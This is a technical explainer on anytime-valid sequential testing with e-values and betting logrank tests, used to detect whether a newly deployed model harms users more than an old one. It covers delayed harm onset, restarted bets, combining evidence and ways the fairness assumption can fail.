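An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the two models are equally harmful. Sokolova and Sokolov explain it as the winnings of a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and, before each harm event, bets on which model the next harmed user will have. If the models are equally harmful, the odds are fair and no strategy makes money on average. A stake that has grown large is therefore evidence of extra harm.

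Under Ville's inequality (1939), if the models are equally harmful, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For an α of 0.025, the threshold is 40.

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as the stake reaches 40. All the bets were fair, so the average stake is still at most 1. If the chance of reaching 40 is p, those cases alone contribute 40p to the average, so p cannot exceed 1/40.

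The limit covers all looks combined, however many there are, so staff can check the stake every hour, stop for any reason, or extend the study because the results look suspicious.

### The logrank test as a series of bets

ter Schure and colleagues turn the logrank test into such a bet. The developer picks a hazard ratio to bet on, usually the smallest one that would matter. After each harm event, the stake is multiplied by

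(probability of this outcome under the chosen ratio) / (probability if the models are equally harmful)

With equal groups and a bet on a ratio of 1.5, the next event has probability 0.6 of coming from the new model if that ratio is correct, and 0.5 if the two models are equally harmful. An event from the new model therefore multiplies the stake by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and an event from the old model multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the models are equally harmful, these two outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair.

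The same rule works for unequal groups. If 10% of the users at risk have the new model, the multipliers are 1.43 and 0.95. In the toy case with five events, where the numbers at risk keep changing, the stake ends at 1.2 × 1.21 × 0.81 × 1.2 × 1.22 = 1.73, far below 40. The calculation uses no normal approximation, so the error guarantee holds from the first event.

*Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes* develops a related method for companies that track support calls or crashes after a product change. The method gives running confidence limits for the event rate in each group and for the difference between the two rates.

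The table compares the bet on 1.5 with the earlier boundaries for four looks.

| Events | Smallest split that signals (new to old), bet on 1.5 | O'Brien–Fleming-type | Pocock-type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 81 to 49 | 90 to 40 | 79 to 51 |
| 260 | 153 to 107 | 154 to 106 | 150 to 110 |
| 390 | 224 to 166 | 219 to 171 | 219 to 171 |
| 520 | 296 to 224 | 283 to 237 | 287 to 233 |

The bet is almost as sensitive as the Pocock-type boundary at the first look, even though it allows a look after every event. It is the strictest of the three at the last two looks, because the gambler breaks even only if about 55% of events come from the new model.

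If harm starts at once, the bet signals after about seven and a half weeks on average, compared with 10 weeks for the O'Brien–Fleming boundary planned for 520 events. An O'Brien–Fleming plan for only 270 events would be about as fast as the bet. But if the harm started after a 12-week delay, that smaller plan would reach its last event little more than a week later.

### What a delay does to the stake

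A fair bet keeps its value on average, but a typical gambler still loses money. A gain of 20% followed by a loss of 20% leaves 0.96 of the stake. Logarithms make this easy to track, because they turn the multiplications into additions. The average change in the log of the stake per event is

before onset: 0.5 × ln 1.2 + 0.5 × ln 0.8 = −0.020

after onset: 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = +0.020

With a 12-week delay, the 240 events before onset lower the log of the stake by about 4.9, which leaves a typical stake of less than 0.01. The 350 events after onset raise the log by about 7.0. At week 26 it is therefore about 2.1, below the 3.7 (ln 40) required for a signal.

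The expected split at week 26 is 330 to 260. To signal then, the bet needs a split of 334 to 256, and a single logrank test needs 319 to 271. The actual counts vary by chance by about a dozen either way, so the bet has about a 44% chance of signalling by week 26, and the single logrank test has an 82% chance. With an 18-week delay, the bet's chance is about 10%.

Events that occur before the extra harm begins weaken the bet more than the logrank test. The noise they add to the logrank test grows with the square root of their number, while the gambler's losses grow in direct proportion to it. Recovering 12 weeks of losses takes nearly 10 weeks of extra harm, and the stake must then grow from 1 to 40 to produce a signal. The chance of a signal reaches 80% at about week 37.

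### Smaller, later and restarted bets

The simplest fix is to bet on a smaller hazard ratio. With a bet on 1.25, the log of the stake falls by only 0.006 per event before the harm begins and rises by 0.016 per event afterward, ending at about 4.1 in the 12-week case. However, the test is slower to signal when harm is immediate.

Estimating the ratio from the data works less well. Ter Schure and colleagues describe a version that bets on the hazard ratio estimated from all the events so far. When harm starts after a delay, that estimate still averages in the harmless weeks, and the gambler also loses money on bad early bets. With the expected counts, this version ends at about 1.2.

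A better repair is to spread the stake over possible onset times. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, so the developer can bet part of the stake at once and the rest later. Suppose the developer starts betting half at the first event and divides the other half equally among bets that start at weeks 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. The bet that starts at week 12 gets one twelfth of the stake, which lowers its log value by ln 12, or 2.5. It avoids the early losses of 4.9, so its log value ends at 7.0 − 2.5 = 4.5, enough for a signal on its own.

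The table gives approximate results for bets checked after every event, with two of the earlier four-look plans for comparison. The figures for the divided stake are bounds, because they include only one part of the stake at a time.

| Plan | Harm at once: average wait | Harm after 12 weeks: signal by week 26 | Harm after 18 weeks: signal by week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stake on 1.5 | 7.6 weeks | 44% | 10% |
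| Whole stake on 1.25 | 9.3 weeks | 61% | 17% |
| Half at once, half in six later parts | at most 9 weeks | at least 68% | at least 21% |
| O'Brien–Fleming-type, four looks | 14.6 weeks | 81% | 37% |
| Half of alpha kept for the end, four looks | 11.5 weeks | 80% | 36% |

The divided stake looks like the best of the three bets. It detects immediate harm sooner than either four-look plan, partly because it allows more looks. Its power against delayed harm is lower at week 26, but the developer can keep testing, and with a 12-week delay its power reaches 80% by about week 29.

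Without a planned end, the developer must keep part of the stake for later and later onsets of harm, and these shares must shrink because they cannot add up to more than 1. The extra time needed to detect harm grows slowly as the shares shrink. It takes about 14 extra weeks of harm to make up for a share of only one thousandth.

The other repair is to restart the bet by topping the stake back up to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that early losses don't build up. In the running example, a restarted bet with a threshold of 40 signals on average about six weeks after the harm begins, whether that is in week 12 or week 112.

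However, the top-ups add money that was not won by betting, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. Statisticians call such a scheme an e-detector, and it guarantees only that the average number of events before a false alarm is at least the threshold. The threshold here is 40, so the guaranteed average is only 40 events, or two weeks. The actual average is about 2,200 events, or a little over two years, and the chance of a false alarm within 26 weeks is roughly one in five. Raising the threshold to about 350 cuts that chance to 2.5% in each half-year and lengthens the average wait for an alarm after onset to 10 weeks.

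*What Changed?* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting changes in data streams, found that a plain betting test raised no false alarms but took about 20% longer to react. A restarted version of the test regained sensitivity after a change, with no measured drawback. But the benchmark ran each kind of stream only ten times, and ten runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 26%.

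Both guarantees have drawbacks, but for a service that will run for years, a stated number of false alarms per year is easier to accept than a lifetime limit, which makes each later harm harder to detect.

### Power compared with alpha spending

A test that allows a look at any time has less power at a fixed end date. For a 90% chance of detecting an immediate hazard ratio of 1.5, the betting test needs up to about 360 events, though it usually stops long before that. A test with a single look needs 256 events, one with four O'Brien–Fleming-type looks needs 260, and one with four Pocock-type looks needs 301.

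ter Schure and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 80% power and an alpha of 0.05. Their test always needed a larger maximum number of events than continuous O'Brien–Fleming monitoring. The average number before stopping was also higher, but still about the same as or smaller than a single-look logrank test needs.

Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a trial with yes-or-no outcomes and 20 looks. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary had 86.1% power and the e-value test had 72.3%, and both stopped after about 140 patients per group on average. With five looks, the gap in power was wider, 87% against 69%. The gap also depended heavily on the size of the effect, ranging from about 2 to 28 percentage points across 18 designs.

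They report that the e-value test becomes more powerful than O'Brien–Fleming when someone looks after every pair of patients, with 75% power against 10%. The 10% is probably an artefact, as described earlier. The reflection principle gives the O'Brien–Fleming boundary about 86% power under continuous monitoring, so the e-value test is probably never the more powerful of the two in this trial. The advantage of the e-value test is that it needs no planned end.

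The size of the bet matters as much as the choice of method. In the same simulation, risking 31% of the stake on each pair of patients gave the highest power, 72%. Power fell to 12% when the bet was 10% of the stake, and to 59% when it was 50%. The false alarm rate stayed below 2.5% throughout, so it would not reveal that a badly chosen bet was making the test miss harm.

### Adding up evidence and giving an all-clear

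Analysts can multiply e-values from separate studies, even if the result of one study prompted the next. Suppose a developer tests three successive updates on newly randomised users, and the final e-values are 3, 4 and 5. None reaches the threshold of 40, but their product is 60, which is evidence that at least one update increased harm, though it doesn't show which one.

To combine results from several tests, the developer must multiply the final stakes, not the highest ones. Jacobs and de Roos (2026), in *A martingale framework for survival tests*, give an example from a trial of chemotherapy with and without radiation. The stake in the anytime-valid logrank test peaked at 134, above their threshold of 20, and ended at 0.28. An ordinary logrank test at the end gave a P value of 0.25. Repeated looks detected an early difference that the final test missed, but anyone combining the completed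 trial with another should use 0.28.

A bet can also support an all-clear. The developer bets against a hazard ratio of 1.5 or more, multiplying the stake by 0.83 for each event under the new model and by 1.25 for each event under the old one. If the models are equally harmful, the stake reaches 40 after about nine weeks on average. If harm takes 12 weeks to appear, an all-clear at that point would come about three weeks before the harm begins. The bet should therefore start at the suspected onset, which moves the expected all-clear to about week 21.

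### When the bet is not fair

Ville's inequality holds only if the bets are fair when nothing is wrong. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested this assumption on software that forecasts quantities such as electricity use and traffic. Their monitor looked for changes by betting on the order of recent forecast errors. On artificial data in which the order carried no information, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On five real data streams, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, when the guarantee would have allowed about 7. E-detectors also raised an alarm in all 135.

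The real streams may have contained real changes, so those alarms alone do not prove that the bets were unfair. But the full system also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data that contained no change.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, identified overlapping data as one cause. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of them, and a single surprise affected many errors in a row. In a controlled simulation, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee when the monitor's error model was correct.

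A harm dashboard could easily have the same fault. If it shows the total harm events of the past 28 days and staff bet on that total every day, they count each event 28 times. The developer should bet on each event only once.

Linked harms also make the bet unfair. Suppose a scam harms five members of a family who all have the same model. If the test treats them as five separate events, it multiplies the stake by 1.2⁵ = 2.49 or 0.8⁵ = 0.33. The average is 1.41, so the gambler expects to gain 41% from each such family even when the models are equally harmful. The test can avoid this problem by placing only one bet per family.

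Without a comparison group, the bet is fair only if the assumed baseline harm rate is correct. For a bet on a hazard ratio of 1.5, a 10% rise in background harm above that baseline increases the chance of ever raising a false alarm from 2.5% to about 12%. If the rise exceeds about 23%, a false alarm is eventually certain.

Zampieri (2025), in *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values*, bets on which group each person was in, given the person's outcome. The error guarantee then depends only on the randomisation, which is a firmer basis than a model of how often harm occurs.

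Ter Schure and colleagues warn that when users join at different times, the guarantee can fail if the test orders events by time since each person joined. A harm reported today in a new user's third week would then come before bets the developer has already settled. The developer can instead take events in calendar order and compare each harmed user only with others who joined in the same week. The size of the bet can still depend on exposure, so the developer could bet only on harms to users past their twelfth week.

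Han and Qu recommend testing the deployed monitor itself on data with no change. A developer can do this with old logs by randomly dividing users of a single model into two groups and replaying the monitor many times. If families or companies will share a model in the real study, the random division should also keep each family or company in one group. The monitor should signal in no more than about 2.5% of the replays.
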